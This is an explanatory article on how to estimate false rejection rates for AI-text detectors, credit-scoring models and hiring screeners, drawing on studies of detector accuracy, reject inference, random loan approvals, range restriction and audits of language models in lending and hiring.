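Small tests of commercial detectors often find no false rejections. *Synthetic Sources?* (Allaham and Diakopoulos, 2026) tested Pangram and GPTZero on 200 human texts from RAID, a public benchmark, before using a detector to study the sources that AI search engines cite. Neither detector flagged any of the texts. By the rule of three, each detector could still falsely reject up to 1.5% of such texts.

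The companies report error rates of roughly one in 10,000. To support that claim, a test would need to cover about 30,000 texts without an error, so the results from the 200 texts are consistent with it but are weak evidence for it.

The researchers also tested 105 recent articles from websites that journalists had identified as publishing AI-written material. If all the articles were AI-written, each detector missed about 30% of them.

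### What old text can miss

Text written before ChatGPT is plentiful, easy to obtain, and needs no labeling. It also often comes from the same source as the text a team wants to judge. A university can test a detector on past applications, and a publisher can use its back catalogue.

But a detector's false rejection rate can change as writing changes. Park and colleagues also had documents from 2023 to 2025, and MAGE flagged only 10.1% of these before editing, compared with 21.9% of the earlier ones. If MAGE still wrongly flagged 21.9% of human documents, at most 46% of the later documents could be human, and even that would require MAGE to have missed every machine-written one. It is much more likely that its false rejection rate fell, because people's writing changed or because customers sent in different kinds of document.

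A detector's false positive rate can rise as easily as it can fall, but a rise is harder to detect. If a detector flags more text this year than in 2021, either more people are using AI or the detector is wrongly flagging more human writing. Visokay and colleagues allow for changes in the detector's accuracy by letting the error rates in their model shift once after the control period. The estimated size of that shift depends partly on their assumptions, because the later pages have no labels.

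Old text may also be in a detector's training data, since developers need writing that is certainly human and have the same reason as researchers to look for it before 2022. A detector may do better on pages it has already seen, just as a judge may recognise a memorised reference solution. This is a particular concern with public webpages and benchmarks. Admissions essays are private, so the low rates that Isley and colleagues found are probably the best evidence here that commercial detectors rarely flag unaided human writing.

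### People who use AI for permitted editing

Some universities let students use AI to correct their English. At these universities, it is a mistake to punish a student because a detector flagged an essay that AI only lightly edited. Text written before ChatGPT can't show how often this would happen, because none of it was edited with ChatGPT.

*Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues, 2026) tested two detectors, Pangram and GPTZero, on abstracts of academic publications in chemistry, computer science, political science and theology. The sample had 306 abstracts from 2013–15 and 336 from 2023–25. The study ran both detectors on each original abstract and on a version that a language model, Gemini 3 Flash, had edited to improve the prose.

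| Text | Pangram flagged | GPTZero flagged | Is a flag an error? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013–15, original | 0% | 0% | Yes |
| 2013–15, edited by AI | 64.4% | 37.6% | Yes, if the rules allow the editing |
| 2023–25, original | 14.9% | 8.9% | Unknown |
| 2023–25, edited by AI | 80.1% | 48.5% | Unknown |

The second row matters most for students. Abstracts that were never flagged in their original form were often flagged after an AI polished them. *ChatGPT-polished scientific writing and AI detection* (Du and Koga, 2025) describes a similar result from another team, in which detectors classified 97% to 100% of human-written letters as human but flagged 75% to 85% of them after ChatGPT polished the wording.

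These figures may overstate the risk for a student who only corrects grammar. Karr and colleagues asked the model to improve the prose and make at least some changes, which allows much more rewriting than a grammar check. The detectors weren't necessarily malfunctioning either, since GPTZero's "AI" label is meant to include human text that an AI has rewritten. A university that permits such rewriting therefore shouldn't treat the label as evidence of cheating.

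The flags on the 2023–25 originals are not confirmed errors, because the authors may have used AI. Pangram flagged 26.6% of the recent theology abstracts but only 2.1% of those in chemistry. Theologians may use AI more than chemists do, or Pangram may wrongly flag their prose more often. It flagged none of the 74 older theology abstracts, which is evidence against the second explanation. But it could still be wrongly flagging the recent ones if theologians now write differently, or if its training data included the older abstracts.

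A university that allows some AI editing could build a more suitable known-good set from its own archive. It would take essays from before 2022, make only the AI edits its rules permit, and count how many the detector flags. To test for changes in how people write, it would also need new essays from people it knows did not use AI. AITDNA, one of the datasets Visokay and colleagues used, includes 95 such texts by recruited authors.

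## Credit: repaid loans and randomly approved applicants

Lenders have plenty of known-good cases in the borrowers who repaid, but an earlier judge had already approved all of them, because an applicant has a repayment record only if a lender approved the loan. Old essays don't have this problem, since a person wrote them whether or not anyone ever ran a detector on them.

### The repaid-loans test

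The obvious way to test a new credit model is to run it on past borrowers who repaid and count how many it would refuse. Suppose 10,000 people apply for a loan, and 7,000 of them would repay. The lender's old rule approved 2,800 of the 7,000 and refused the other 4,200. The new model refuses 5% of the 2,800 and half of the 4,200, though nobody can observe the second figure.

| | Would repay | New model refuses | Rate |
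|---|---|---|---|
| Approved by the old rule | 2,800 | 140 | 5% |
| Refused by the old rule | 4,200 | 2,100 | 50% |
| All | 7,000 | 2,240 | 32% |

The test gives a false rejection rate of 5%, but the true rate is 32%, because nearly all of the good applicants whom the new model refuses are missing from the test.

A gap in this direction is likely because lenders usually build a new model from the records of people they accepted, using much of the same information as the old rule. If that rule refused nearly everyone with a short credit history, the new model has few examples of such people repaying and may well refuse them too.

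The missing group can be much larger than in this example. *Hidden Tails* (2026) uses 2012 records from LendingClub, an American lending website, which cover 337,277 rejected applications and 53,367 loans, 44,723 of which were repaid. If every rejected applicant would have repaid, the people who did repay make up only 12% of those who would have. If a new model refused 5% of the people who repaid, its true false rejection rate could be anywhere from 0.6% to 89%. The records also describe the two groups differently, giving the amount requested for a rejected application but the amount after any reduction by the credit department for a loan.

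Running the new model on the refused applicants doesn't solve the problem, because nobody knows whether they would have repaid. *AI-BAAM* (2025), a study of lending to small businesses in Malaysia, built a model on approved applicants and ran it on 264 refused ones. The model rated 97% of them high risk and none low risk. The paper concludes that the refusals were not arbitrary but reflected genuine credit risk. However, the result shows only that the model's ratings agree with the lender's decisions, which could happen even if many of the refusals were mistakes.

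### Reject inference

Reject inference is the attempt to supply the missing outcomes for refused applicants. Lenders mostly use it to build better models, but the applicants it labels as good could also serve as a known-good set. Ribeiro and Raimundo (2025), in *Balancing Performance and Reject Inclusion*, review many of the methods. Five common ones work as follows, and each depends on an assumption:

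- Counting every refused applicant as bad assumes that the old rule never refused anyone who would have repaid. This sets the old rule's false rejection rate to zero by definition.
- Extrapolation builds a model on the accepted applicants and uses it to label the refused ones. It assumes that refused people repay as often as accepted people with the same recorded characteristics.
- Parcelling sorts all applicants into bands by predicted risk. If 10% of the accepted applicants in a band defaulted, the lender might assume twice that rate for the refused ones and label a random 20% of them as bad. This works only if the lender chooses the right multiplier.
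- Reweighting gives each accepted applicant a weight of 1 divided by the chance of acceptance, as in the tutoring-website example. It makes the same assumption as extrapolation.
- The Heckman model, named after the economist James Heckman, has one equation for acceptance and another for repayment, and estimates whether their errors are correlated. It can allow for unrecorded information that affected both, such as a loan officer's impression of the applicant. It assumes that the errors follow a normal distribution.

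*Reject Inference, Augmentation and Sample Selection* (Banasik and Crook, 2007) gives an example in which most of these methods fail. If the old rule refused everyone with a court judgment for unpaid debt, no accepted applicant has such a judgment, so a new model has no data on how people with one repay. The Heckman model doesn't help either if the lender followed its rule exactly, because it relies on a correlation between the unexplained parts of acceptance and repayment, and acceptance then has no unexplained part.

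Statisticians can sometimes avoid these assumptions by finding a characteristic that predicts repayment but did not affect the approval decision. *The price of a weak shadow variable* (Bücker, 2026) reanalysed a published credit-scoring study and found no usable characteristic of this kind. This is unsurprising, because a lender trying to predict repayment will use any characteristic that helps.

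Some newer methods label only the refused applicants whose repayment a model can predict fairly confidently. Ribeiro and Raimundo's version, confident inlier extrapolation, first uses an outlier detector to find the refused applicants who most resemble accepted ones. It labels those with confident predictions, adds them to the training data and repeats the process. The researchers tested it on two large credit datasets, mainly with a measure called kickout, which compares the applicants a model would accept before and after reject inference. The new version scores higher if it drops people who defaulted rather than people who repaid. Their method consistently beat older ones on this measure. But the refused applicants in the data had no known outcomes, so the tests couldn't show how many of them would have repaid. The method also avoids labelling the applicants least like past borrowers,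 about whom the lender knows least.

According to *Reject Inference* (2025), some researchers attribute any benefit from reject inference to pure chance, while others consider it good practice that can bring moderate gains. Lenders still use it. *Driving Financial Inclusion Through Advanced Scoring with Alternative Data* (2025) describes parcelling as crucial to a model for subprime borrowers (those with poor credit records).

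### A lender that approved almost everyone

The best way to find out whether refused applicants would have repaid is to lend to them. In *Sample selection bias in credit scoring models* (2003), Banasik, Crook and Thomas used records from a British lender that had done so. To learn about the people it normally refused, the lender occasionally accepted nearly everyone who applied for one of its products, and it recorded what its usual rule would have decided.

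The sample contains 12,208 people who applied in 1997. The researchers counted a borrower as bad if the lender sent the account for debt recovery within 12 months. By that standard, 7,982 (65%) were good. A very small number of people may be missing because the lender turned them away when they first enquired.

The usual rule would have accepted about two thirds of the applicants, and Banasik and Crook report that nearly 30% of those were bad. These figures imply a false rejection rate of about 28%. More than half of the people the rule refused would have been good borrowers. The repaid-loans test would have given a false rejection rate of 0%, because every borrower in an ordinary year had already passed the rule.

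The sample also shows how the rate changes with the cutoff. Crook and Banasik (2002), in *Does Reject Inference Really Improve the Performance of Application Scoring Models?*, built an acceptance rule from the 2,540 Scottish applicants and used it to rank the other 9,668, who lived in England and Wales. Their counts give these results:

| Applicants accepted | False rejection rate | Lowest possible rate | Bad borrowers accepted | Refused applicants who were good |
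|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top fifth | 73% | 70% | 6% | 61% |
| Top two fifths | 49% | 40% | 18% | 54% |
| Top three fifths | 29% | 10% | 39% | 49% |
| Top four fifths | 13% | 0% | 67% | 45% |

The third column shows the rate for a rule that ranked everyone perfectly. Two thirds of these applicants were good, so a lender that accepts only a fifth of them has to refuse at least 70% of the good ones. The 73% in the first row is almost entirely due to the strict cutoff. In the third row, about two thirds of the 29% is due to mistakes in the ranking. A lender that wants fewer false rejections should find out whether the cutoff or the ranking is responsible, because a better model can correct only the ranking.

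Crook and Banasik then tested what a lender with the strictest cutoff could learn from its own borrowers by building a repayment model on part of the top fifth. The model classified 89.8% of the other borrowers in the top fifth correctly, but only 72.6% of a sample of all applicants. In both tests they set the cutoff so that the model predicted the right number of bad borrowers, which meant it wrongly refused as many good borrowers as it wrongly accepted bad ones. Half of its errors were therefore false rejections, which gives a false rejection rate of 5.7% on the top fifth and 20.6% on all applicants. The two tests used different cutoffs, so part of the increase may come from the cutoff and not from the applicants.

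Reject inference made little difference. Extrapolation hardly changed the model's accuracy, and reweighting reduced it at the strictest cutoff. Banasik and Crook later found that a Heckman-type model also helped negligibly. They also explain why reweighting reduced accuracy. At the strictest cutoff, 167 accepted applicants who resembled refused ones had to represent 5,157 people. About 90% of the 167 were good borrowers, compared with 61% of the people the rule refused.

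Knowing the share of good borrowers among all applicants would have helped more. The model classified 70.2% of all applicants correctly when its cutoff was based only on the top fifth, and 72.6% when the cutoff was based on the true share. That is close to the 73.5% for a model built on all applicants. A lender can estimate the true share from a fairly small random sample.

Data on accepted applicants can also be good enough for building a model but misleading for testing it. At the lender's usual cutoff, Banasik and colleagues found only a minimal difference in accuracy between a model built on accepted applicants and one built on all applicants. Yet Crook and Banasik report that the model built on accepted applicants appeared 76.2% accurate when tested on accepted applicants, but was only 70.8% accurate on all applicants.

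### Applicants approved at random

A more recent sample comes from Monedo, a company that made small loans in Spain. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) uses the company's records of 39,579 accepted applicants, 18,047 rejected applicants and 1,967 applicants approved at random. In the random group, 66% fell at least three months behind on their payments, compared with 39% of the accepted group.

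Neither this paper nor an earlier one on the same data reports a false rejection rate, but the earlier one gives enough information to calculate it. In *Shallow Self-Learning for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring*, Kozodoi, Katsas and colleagues (2019) ranked the randomly approved applicants by predicted risk. When the model was trained only on accepted applicants, 79.4% of the 30% it ranked safest were good borrowers. If it accepted only that 30%, the good borrowers it accepted would make up 23.8% of the sample (30% × 79.4%). Good borrowers made up 34% of the sample, so the model would accept 70% of them and reject 30%.

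The same calculation works for models trained with reject inference:

| Treatment of refused applicants in training | Good borrowers among the safest 30% | False rejection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | 79.4% | 30% |
| Count them all as bad | 72.5% | 36% |
| Extrapolation | 77.5% | 32% |
| Parcelling | 78.5% | 31% |
| The researchers' own method | 80.0% | 29% |

Even a perfect model would refuse about 12% of good borrowers at this acceptance rate. Counting all refused applicants as bad raises the false rejection rate by six points, presumably because the model learns to repeat the old refusals. The other methods are all within two points of leaving the refused applicants out. Like confident inlier extrapolation, the researchers' own method labels only some of the refused applicants and excludes those least like the accepted ones. The sample contains about 670 good borrowers, so each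 rate has a margin of error of three or four points.

The two papers concentrate on measures other than the false rejection rate. One is AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen good borrower above a randomly chosen bad one. It is 0.5 for a model that guesses and 1 for a perfect one, and it doesn't involve a cutoff. Another is the bad rate, the share of accepted applicants who default, which leaves out everyone the model refuses. The papers' results on these measures do show how unreliable it is to test a model on accepted applicants.

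In the 2024 paper, AUC estimates based on accepted applicants typically missed the value for the random sample by 0.123. A method called Bayesian evaluation reduced the error to 0.011. It takes each refused applicant's probability of default from an existing model and draws an outcome at random with that probability. It then calculates the AUC for accepted and refused applicants together, and averages the result over many draws. The same procedure could estimate a false rejection rate, but a low AUC error doesn't guarantee an accurate estimate. If the existing model overestimated the risk of refused applicants, the procedure would undercount those who would have repaid.

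Kozodoi and colleagues also ran a simulation in which they knew every applicant's outcome. The lender would have expected a bad rate of 1.4% based on accepted applicants, but the actual rate was 21%. Bayesian evaluation removed only about half of this error.

The bias can also make a model look worse than it is. In the 2019 paper, the basic model had an AUC of 0.730 on accepted applicants and 0.801 on the random sample. Crook and Banasik found the reverse for their strictest cutoff, where the AUC was 0.865 on the top fifth and 0.782 on everyone. A lender therefore can't correct its results just by assuming they are too optimistic.

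Choosing between models is no easier. In 2019, Kozodoi and colleagues ranked 28 models by their AUC on accepted applicants and again by their AUC on the random sample. The correlation between the two rankings was −0.0009, so a lender that picked the best performer on accepted applicants might as well have picked at random. However, the models were all variants of one method, and many may have been about equally good. With only 28 models, the result is also consistent with a true correlation of up to about 0.37. Rankings by the kickout measure, which Kozodoi and colleagues introduced in the same paper, had a correlation of 0.41 with rankings on the random sample. This gives some support to Ribeiro and Raimundo's use of the measure.

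### The cost and ethics of random approval

Random approval costs money because many of the borrowers default. To estimate profits, Kozodoi and colleagues assumed an average loan of $375 at 17.33% interest, based on American small loans. If a lender recovers half of what a defaulter owes, it loses about $155 on each default and earns about $65 on each repaid loan. With a bad rate of 66%, 1,967 random loans would lose about $158,000. A large lender may find that loss reasonable. But the average American personal loan in early 2019 was $17,100, and at that size the same experiment would require lending almost $34 million.

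Random approval can also harm borrowers. About 1,300 people in Monedo's random sample fell at least three months behind, and some of them would have been better off without the loan. But about 670 people repaid, and normal screening would have refused many of them. Many countries require lenders to check that a borrower can afford a loan. A lender could exclude applicants who seem almost certain to default, but the measured false-rejection rate would then not cover them.

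Approving a small random share of the applicants whom the model refuses is much cheaper. Suppose the new model in the first example is now in use and refuses 4,500 of the 10,000 applicants, including the 2,240 who would repay. The lender approves a random 3% of the 4,500, or 135 people, and 67 of them repay. This suggests that about 2,230 of the refused applicants would have repaid, which gives a false rejection rate of 32%, with an interval of about 28% to 35%. On the loan terms above, the lender would lose about $6,200 on the 135 loans, but would learn far more from them about the model's false rejections than it did from the 2,800 repaid loans.

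Scarone and Baeza-Yates (2026) tested this approach on three real datasets. Approving 2% to 5% of refused applicants was enough to show how seriously past refusals had distorted the data, at almost no cost. However, approving none of them gave the highest overall accuracy, so a lender that judges the experiment by accuracy alone may abandon it.

Some lenders may prefer to approve only applicants just below the cutoff, who are less likely to default, but this makes the sample unrepresentative as well as cheaper. In Crook and Banasik's data, 81% of the second fifth of applicants were good borrowers, compared with 61% of everyone below the top fifth. A lender that accepted the top fifth and sampled only the second would estimate a false rejection rate of 78% instead of 73%. If it accepted the top three fifths and sampled only the fourth, it would estimate 31% instead of 29%. A good compromise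 is to approve 10% of the applicants near the cutoff and 1% of those further down, then reweight the results to account for the different approval rates.

Lenders can also find out how refused applicants handled loans from other companies. Crook and Banasik describe a study of business leases that did this with credit bureau records. Its estimates of how many applicants were bad risks were considerably more accurate than estimates from accepted applicants alone. This method requires no extra lending, but it misses people whom every lender refused. Another company's loan may also have been smaller or cheaper, and so easier to repay.

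### Language models that assess loan applications

Researchers have begun to test language models as loan officers, but mostly for discrimination rather than false rejections. *Hidden in the Reasons* (2026) gave four small open-weight models real American mortgage applications and varied the racial make-up of the applicant's neighbourhood, collecting 267,936 responses. The models' reasons for refusals matched the real lenders' decisions poorly, and often slightly worse for the versions set in minority neighbourhoods. Instructions to avoid bias didn't consistently reduce the disparities. Closer agreement with the lenders wouldn't have shown that the refusals were right, because lenders also refuse people who would have repaid.

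Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, sent 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage to five models, changing only the applicant's name. None of their 36 planned comparisons between groups showed a significant difference after statistical correction. This is some evidence against discrimination by name, though the models nearly always identified the more obvious tests as tests. The comparisons don't measure how often the models refuse good applicants, because a model that wrongly refused 40% of them in every group would also show no difference.

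*Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) gives an example that comes closer to identifying a false rejection. A language model approved an application for a $3,064 loan written in flawless English, but refused a version with the same financial details but frequent grammatical errors. If only the finances should matter, one decision must be wrong, but the pair doesn't show which.

A lender could test whether grammatical errors cause false rejections by adding them to applications from people who repaid. It would run the model several times on both versions of each application and compare the refusal rates. Any consistent increase would be false rejections caused by the errors. Like the repaid-loans test, this would leave out everyone the lender had refused.

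## Hiring: successful employees and rejected applicants

Employers can see how well people do a job only if they hire them, so a common way to check a résumé-screening tool is to run it on the applications of current employees who perform well.

Psychologists who study hiring call this approach concurrent validation, because the employer collects the tool's scores and the performance ratings at about the same time. In predictive validation, the employer scores applicants, ideally hires without looking at the scores, and compares the scores with job performance months or years later.

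Current employees are convenient to test, but they differ from good applicants in several ways:

- They passed an earlier filter. If the company's old software removed everyone with a gap of more than six months between jobs, the test can't reveal that the new tool does the same.
- They stayed. People who did the job well and left for a better one are missing, so the test may not show that the tool rejects applicants who change jobs often.
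- The company trained them. A good analyst may have learned a programming language after joining. A tool that requires the language would accept this person today but would have rejected the original application.
- Their résumés may be new. An updated résumé lists the employee's current job, which may match the vacancy almost word for word.

Predictive validation avoids the last two problems, and the employer can keep the records of people who leave. A quicker alternative is to use the original applications of everyone the company hired in a past year, including those who have since left. But neither method covers the applicants the employer rejected.

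### Range restriction

Psychologists usually report a hiring tool's accuracy as a validity coefficient, the correlation between its scores and job performance. If an employer hires mainly high scorers, the employees' scores vary less than the applicants' did (range restriction), and the correlation is usually weaker among employees than it would be among all applicants.

The American military measured the effect during the Second World War, when it let about 1,000 candidates into pilot training regardless of their test scores. Robert Thorndike reported in *Personnel Selection* (1949) that the scores correlated at 0.64 with success in training for the whole group. Among the candidates who would have met the later pass mark, the correlation was only 0.18.

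Few employers can hire everyone, so they estimate the correlation among applicants from the correlation r among employees. The standard correction is

corrected r = U·r ÷ √(1 + r²(U² − 1))

where U is the standard deviation of the applicants' scores divided by that of the employees' scores. Suppose r is 0.25, and the standard deviation is 10 points among applicants and 6 among employees. U is then 1.67, and the corrected correlation is 0.417 ÷ 1.054, or 0.40. The formula assumes that the employer selected people on these same scores, and that the scores predict performance equally well at every level.

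A correlation isn't a false rejection rate, but it implies one if we know the cutoff and the share of good applicants. Suppose half of the applicants would do the job well and the tool accepts half. If scores and performance follow a normal distribution, the false rejection rate is 1/2 − arcsin(r)/π:

| Correlation among applicants | False rejection rate |
|---|---|
| 0 (random choice) | 50% |
| 0.25 | 42% |
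| 0.31 | 40% |
| 0.40 | 37% |
| 0.51 | 33% |

Even a large correction to the correlation therefore changes the false rejection rate by only a few points in this example.

Psychologists disagree about how large the correction should be. In *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection*, Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2022) concluded that selection methods predict performance considerably less well than researchers had thought. They argued that earlier reviews had overcorrected, partly by applying the range restriction found in predictive studies to concurrent ones. In a concurrent study, the employer has often hired people on some basis other than the test, which narrows the range of test scores only indirectly. According to *To correct or not to correct for range restriction*, a commentary on the dispute, Sackett and colleagues hold that the standard deviation of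 employees' scores is then usually at least 90% of that of applicants' scores. At 90%, the correction raises the correlation of 0.25 only to 0.28.

The new estimate for cognitive ability tests was 0.31, down from a widely quoted 0.51. *Is cognitive ability the best predictor of job performance*, an article from the Society for Industrial and Organizational Psychology, reports that structured interviews may be the better predictor.

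Oh, Le and Roth (2023), in *Revisiting Sackett et al.'s (2022) Rationale Behind Their Recommendation*, challenged the claim that restriction is usually so small. In *A reply to commentaries on revisiting the design of selection systems*, Sackett's team maintained that restriction is often negligible in concurrent studies. The team favours correcting when a study reports how much applicants' scores varied, but many older studies don't. An employer with an automated tool can avoid most of this argument, because the tool scores every applicant, which lets the employer calculate U directly.

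### What employers report

Fuller, Raman and colleagues (2021) surveyed more than 2,250 executives in the United States, Britain and Germany for *Hidden Workers*, a report from Harvard Business School and the consultancy Accenture. Among executives whose companies used recruitment software, 88% said that their hiring process screened out high-skilled candidates who could do the job but didn't fit the exact criteria, and 94% said the same of middle-skilled candidates.

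These figures are shares of executives, not of candidates, so they don't give an error rate. The 88% for high-skilled jobs combines the 34% of executives who chose "often" with others who split almost evenly between "always" and "sometimes". Suppose 100 companies each have 1,000 good applicants, and 88 of the companies wrongly reject some of them. The survey result would be 88% whether each of those companies rejects one good applicant or 500, but the overall false rejection rate would be about 0.1% in the first case and 44% in the second.

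The survey also asked about people the employers had hired, which is closer to a test on known-good cases. Only 21% of the employers said that all their high-skilled hires in the previous three years had met every requirement in the job posting. For middle-skilled jobs, 47% said that half or fewer of their hires had. At those companies, a filter that enforced every requirement would have rejected at least half of their middle-skilled hires. The executives were estimating, and some of the hires may have done badly, but this is good evidence that long lists of requirements exclude capable people.

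Fuller and colleagues also found that 48% of employers screened middle-skilled candidates for employment gaps of more than six months. In the Harvard Gazette's *Answer to U.S. labor shortage? 'Hidden' workforce*, Fuller adds that software overlooks veterans because they describe their skills in different words from the job posting. Communications of the ACM's *Algorithmic Hiring Needs a Human Face* gives the example of software rejecting nurses for lacking programming experience when they only needed to use a computer.

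An employer could test for such faults the way a lender could test for the effect of grammatical errors. It might add a seven-month gap to successful employees' original applications, or describe the same skills in military terms. These edits would also represent kinds of applicants that the old filter kept out of the company.

### Interviewing candidates whom recruiters would have refused

An employer can learn more by interviewing people it would normally turn away. *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms* (Cowgill, 2020) describes an experiment at a large company hiring software engineers. An algorithm scored about 40,000 applicants over roughly a year and flagged about 800 who had at least a 10% estimated chance of a job offer. Half of these, chosen at random, automatically got an interview, and human screeners reviewed the other half as usual. The interviewers didn't know about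 the experiment, and the company made an offer to anyone who passed.

Without the algorithm's help, about 50% of the flagged candidates got an interview, 30% were refused and 20% withdrew. The experiment shows how the refused 30% would have done in interviews, because similar candidates in the other half got interviews automatically. Of these extra interviewees, 37% passed.

The 37% is the share of rejected candidates who would have passed. To get the false rejection rate, the denominator must be all candidates who would pass, including those the screeners accepted. For every 100 flagged candidates, the screeners accepted 50 and rejected 30, and about 11 of those 30 would have passed. Cowgill reports that the extra interviewees were "+14%" more likely to pass than candidates chosen by both the algorithm and the screeners. If that is a relative difference, about 16 of the 50 accepted candidates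 passed, and the screeners' false rejection rate was 11 ÷ (11 + 16), or about 41%. If it means 14 percentage points, the rate was about 49%.

This is an error rate for human screeners, and only on the 2% of applicants whom the algorithm ranked highest. The flagged group supplied about 30% of the company's hires. If the company had interviewed only flagged candidates, it would have lost the other 70% or so, who fell below the algorithm's cutoff. Much of this loss would have been due to the strict cutoff, which the company chose to limit the number of extra interviews.

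Passing an interview doesn't prove that somebody will do the job well. But the extra candidates the company hired were also more productive than other hires by a crude measure, the number of lines of code they added and deleted per day.

The experiment also shows why a reviewer shouldn't see the tool's verdict. Screeners agreed with the algorithm's recommendation of a candidate in 85% of cases when they knew about it and 60% when they didn't (leaving out candidates who withdrew). In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Wilson, Sim and colleagues had 528 people screen résumés with the help of simulated AI models whose recommendations favoured candidates of particular races. The participants often followed those recommendations. Recruiters who recheck a tool's rejections may repeat its mistakes unless the employer hides the tool's verdicts and mixes in some accepted candidates.

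### Estimating how many good applicants recruiters refuse

*Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2025) used a large American company's past records instead of an experiment. The company received 88,666 applications between January 2016 and April 2019 for jobs in areas such as consulting and data science. Its recruiters rejected about 95% of them on the résumé alone, and the company hired about 10% of the people it interviewed. The study counted an applicant as good if the company would have hired them after an interview.

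They trained an algorithm on the interviews from 2016 and 2017 and tested it on later applicants. Their published figures imply that if the algorithm had rejected the lower-scoring half of the later interviewees, it would have rejected about 30% of those the company hired. A model that imitated the recruiters' preferences would have rejected about half of those hired, no better than choosing at random.

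The 30% false rejection rate was measured on known-good applicants, who may be a small share of all the good ones. The company hired only 0.6% of applicants and never interviewed about 95%. If 1% of the people it didn't interview would have been hired after an interview, the actual hires were only 39% of the good applicants, and if 5% would have been, the share falls to 11%.

Li and colleagues estimated the missing outcomes by reweighting the interviewed applicants to represent similar applicants who weren't interviewed. They estimated that, with the same number of interviews, the company would have hired 32% of the algorithm's choices, compared with 10% of the recruiters'. If so, the recruiters found at most 10 ÷ 32, or 31%, of the good applicants, so their false rejection rate was at least 69%.

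That conclusion holds only if recruiters had no useful information that was missing from the data. The researchers could partly check this because the company assigned applicants to recruiters at random, and some recruiters were much more lenient than others. If recruiters had a special ability to spot good applicants, the people chosen by strict recruiters should have done better at interview, but they didn't. A bigger problem is that the company might not have had enough vacancies to hire three times as many people. In that case, some of the algorithm's choices would have met the standard without getting a job.

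Following applicants to other employers can also provide evidence about those a company rejects. *A Brave New World of Hiring* describes a field experiment that tracked applicants' later careers and found that an AI assessment predicted their success in finding work substantially better than recruiters did. As with loans from other lenders, this evidence is imperfect, because an applicant may succeed in a different kind of job or fail to find work because other employers make the same mistakes.

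### Language models and made-up résumés

Researchers can avoid the problem of missing outcomes by writing résumés with known qualifications. VoxDev's *AI in hiring* describes a large 2025 experiment in which leading language models scored résumés that differed in the applicant's apparent sex and race. Among applicants with identical qualifications, the models gave women higher scores and Black men lower ones. Like the tests of language models on loan applications, the experiment measured unequal treatment but not how many good applicants the models would reject.

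Mohammadi, Sparla and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritize, Don't Decide*, audited a tool they had built for a Dutch academic jobs website. It suggests an order for reading CVs and learns from the hiring committee's first few judgements, but the committee makes every decision. The tool therefore has no false rejection rate of its own, but it would have one if the committee stopped reading partway down the list.

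In this study, a language model wrote 300 CVs for a real vacancy, half of them relevant by a fixed set of criteria. A committee following the trained tool's order would see 95% of the relevant candidates after reading 49% of the CVs. If the committee stopped there, it would falsely reject the other 5%. With the best possible order, it would need to read 47.5% of the CVs to find the same share of relevant candidates. With the order produced by the language model gpt-5-mini, which had no examples from the committee, it would need to read 58%.

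These results were less impressive than they looked, because the best CVs were also the longest. Every CV in the top quarter was longer than every CV in the other three quarters, so sorting by length put all 75 of the best candidates first. The researchers then made a new set in which all the CVs were supposed to have 700 to 800 words. The trained tool still did well, needing 48% of the pile, but now a simple count of the conferences and journals named in the job posting separated good CVs from bad ones almost perfectly.

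A team that makes its own known-good résumés should check, before testing a tool, whether simple rules based on length and a few keywords can identify them. If they can, a low false rejection rate doesn't show that the tool can recognise a good applicant. Real applicants may describe the same qualifications briefly or in unexpected words.

### Why selection-rate audits don't measure false rejections

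Most legal tests of hiring tools compare how often the tools select people from different groups. Under the four-fifths rule in 1978 US federal guidelines, a group's selection rate is generally evidence of adverse impact if it is below 80% of the highest group's rate. New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since 2023, requires an independent audit of certain automated hiring tools. The auditor divides each group's selection rate by the highest group's rate to get an impact ratio. If the tool gives scores, the auditor instead uses the share of each group that scores above the median, which may be far from the employer's cutoff.

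None of these calculations uses information about who was qualified. The table gives invented results for two tools, each with 1,000 applicants from group A and 1,000 from group B.

| Tool and group | Qualified | Qualified and selected | Unqualified and selected | Selection rate | False rejection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool X, group A | 400 | 200 | 0 | 20% | 50% |
| Tool X, group B | 400 | 100 | 100 | 20% | 75% |
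| Tool Y, group A | 500 | 400 | 0 | 40% | 20% |
| Tool Y, group B | 250 | 200 | 0 | 20% | 20% |

Tool X passes the four-fifths rule with an impact ratio of 1, although it rejects a far larger share of qualified applicants in group B than in the other group. Tool Y fails the rule with a ratio of 0.5, although it rejects the same share of qualified applicants in both groups.

Li and colleagues give a real example of how loosely the two measures are related. They tested a second algorithm that gave extra credit to applicants unlike those in its training data. They estimate that the company would have hired 27% of the applicants this algorithm selected, compared with 32% for the ordinary algorithm. Both selected the same number of people, so their overall false rejection rates would have been fairly close. But the ordinary algorithm selected Black and Hispanic applicants at only 22% of the rate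 for White applicants, while the second selected Black and Hispanic applicants most often and Asian applicants at 40% of that rate. Both would fail a four-fifths test.

Selection-rate audits are still useful because they need no information about job performance and can reveal a large disparity that deserves investigation. To compare false rejection rates, an auditor would also need equally reliable evidence for every group about which applicants were qualified. Current employees may not provide that evidence. If past recruiters demanded more from applicants in group B, the employees from that group would be unusually strong, and the tool's measured false rejection rate for the group would be too low.

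Small samples are also a problem. At the company that Li and colleagues studied, Black and Hispanic applicants made up less than 5% of about 530 hires, or roughly 25 people. If a tool rejected five of the 25, its measured false rejection rate would be 20%, with a 95% Wilson interval from 9% to 39%. Reliably detecting a difference between rates of 10% and 20% takes about 200 qualified applicants in each group. An employer could look for more qualified applicants by interviewing a random sample of the people its tool rejects, but if only 5% of them are qualified, it would have to interview about 1,000 to find 50. It would cost much less to have experts assess a random sample of applications without seeing the tool's verdicts, though the experts may share the recruiters' prejudices.
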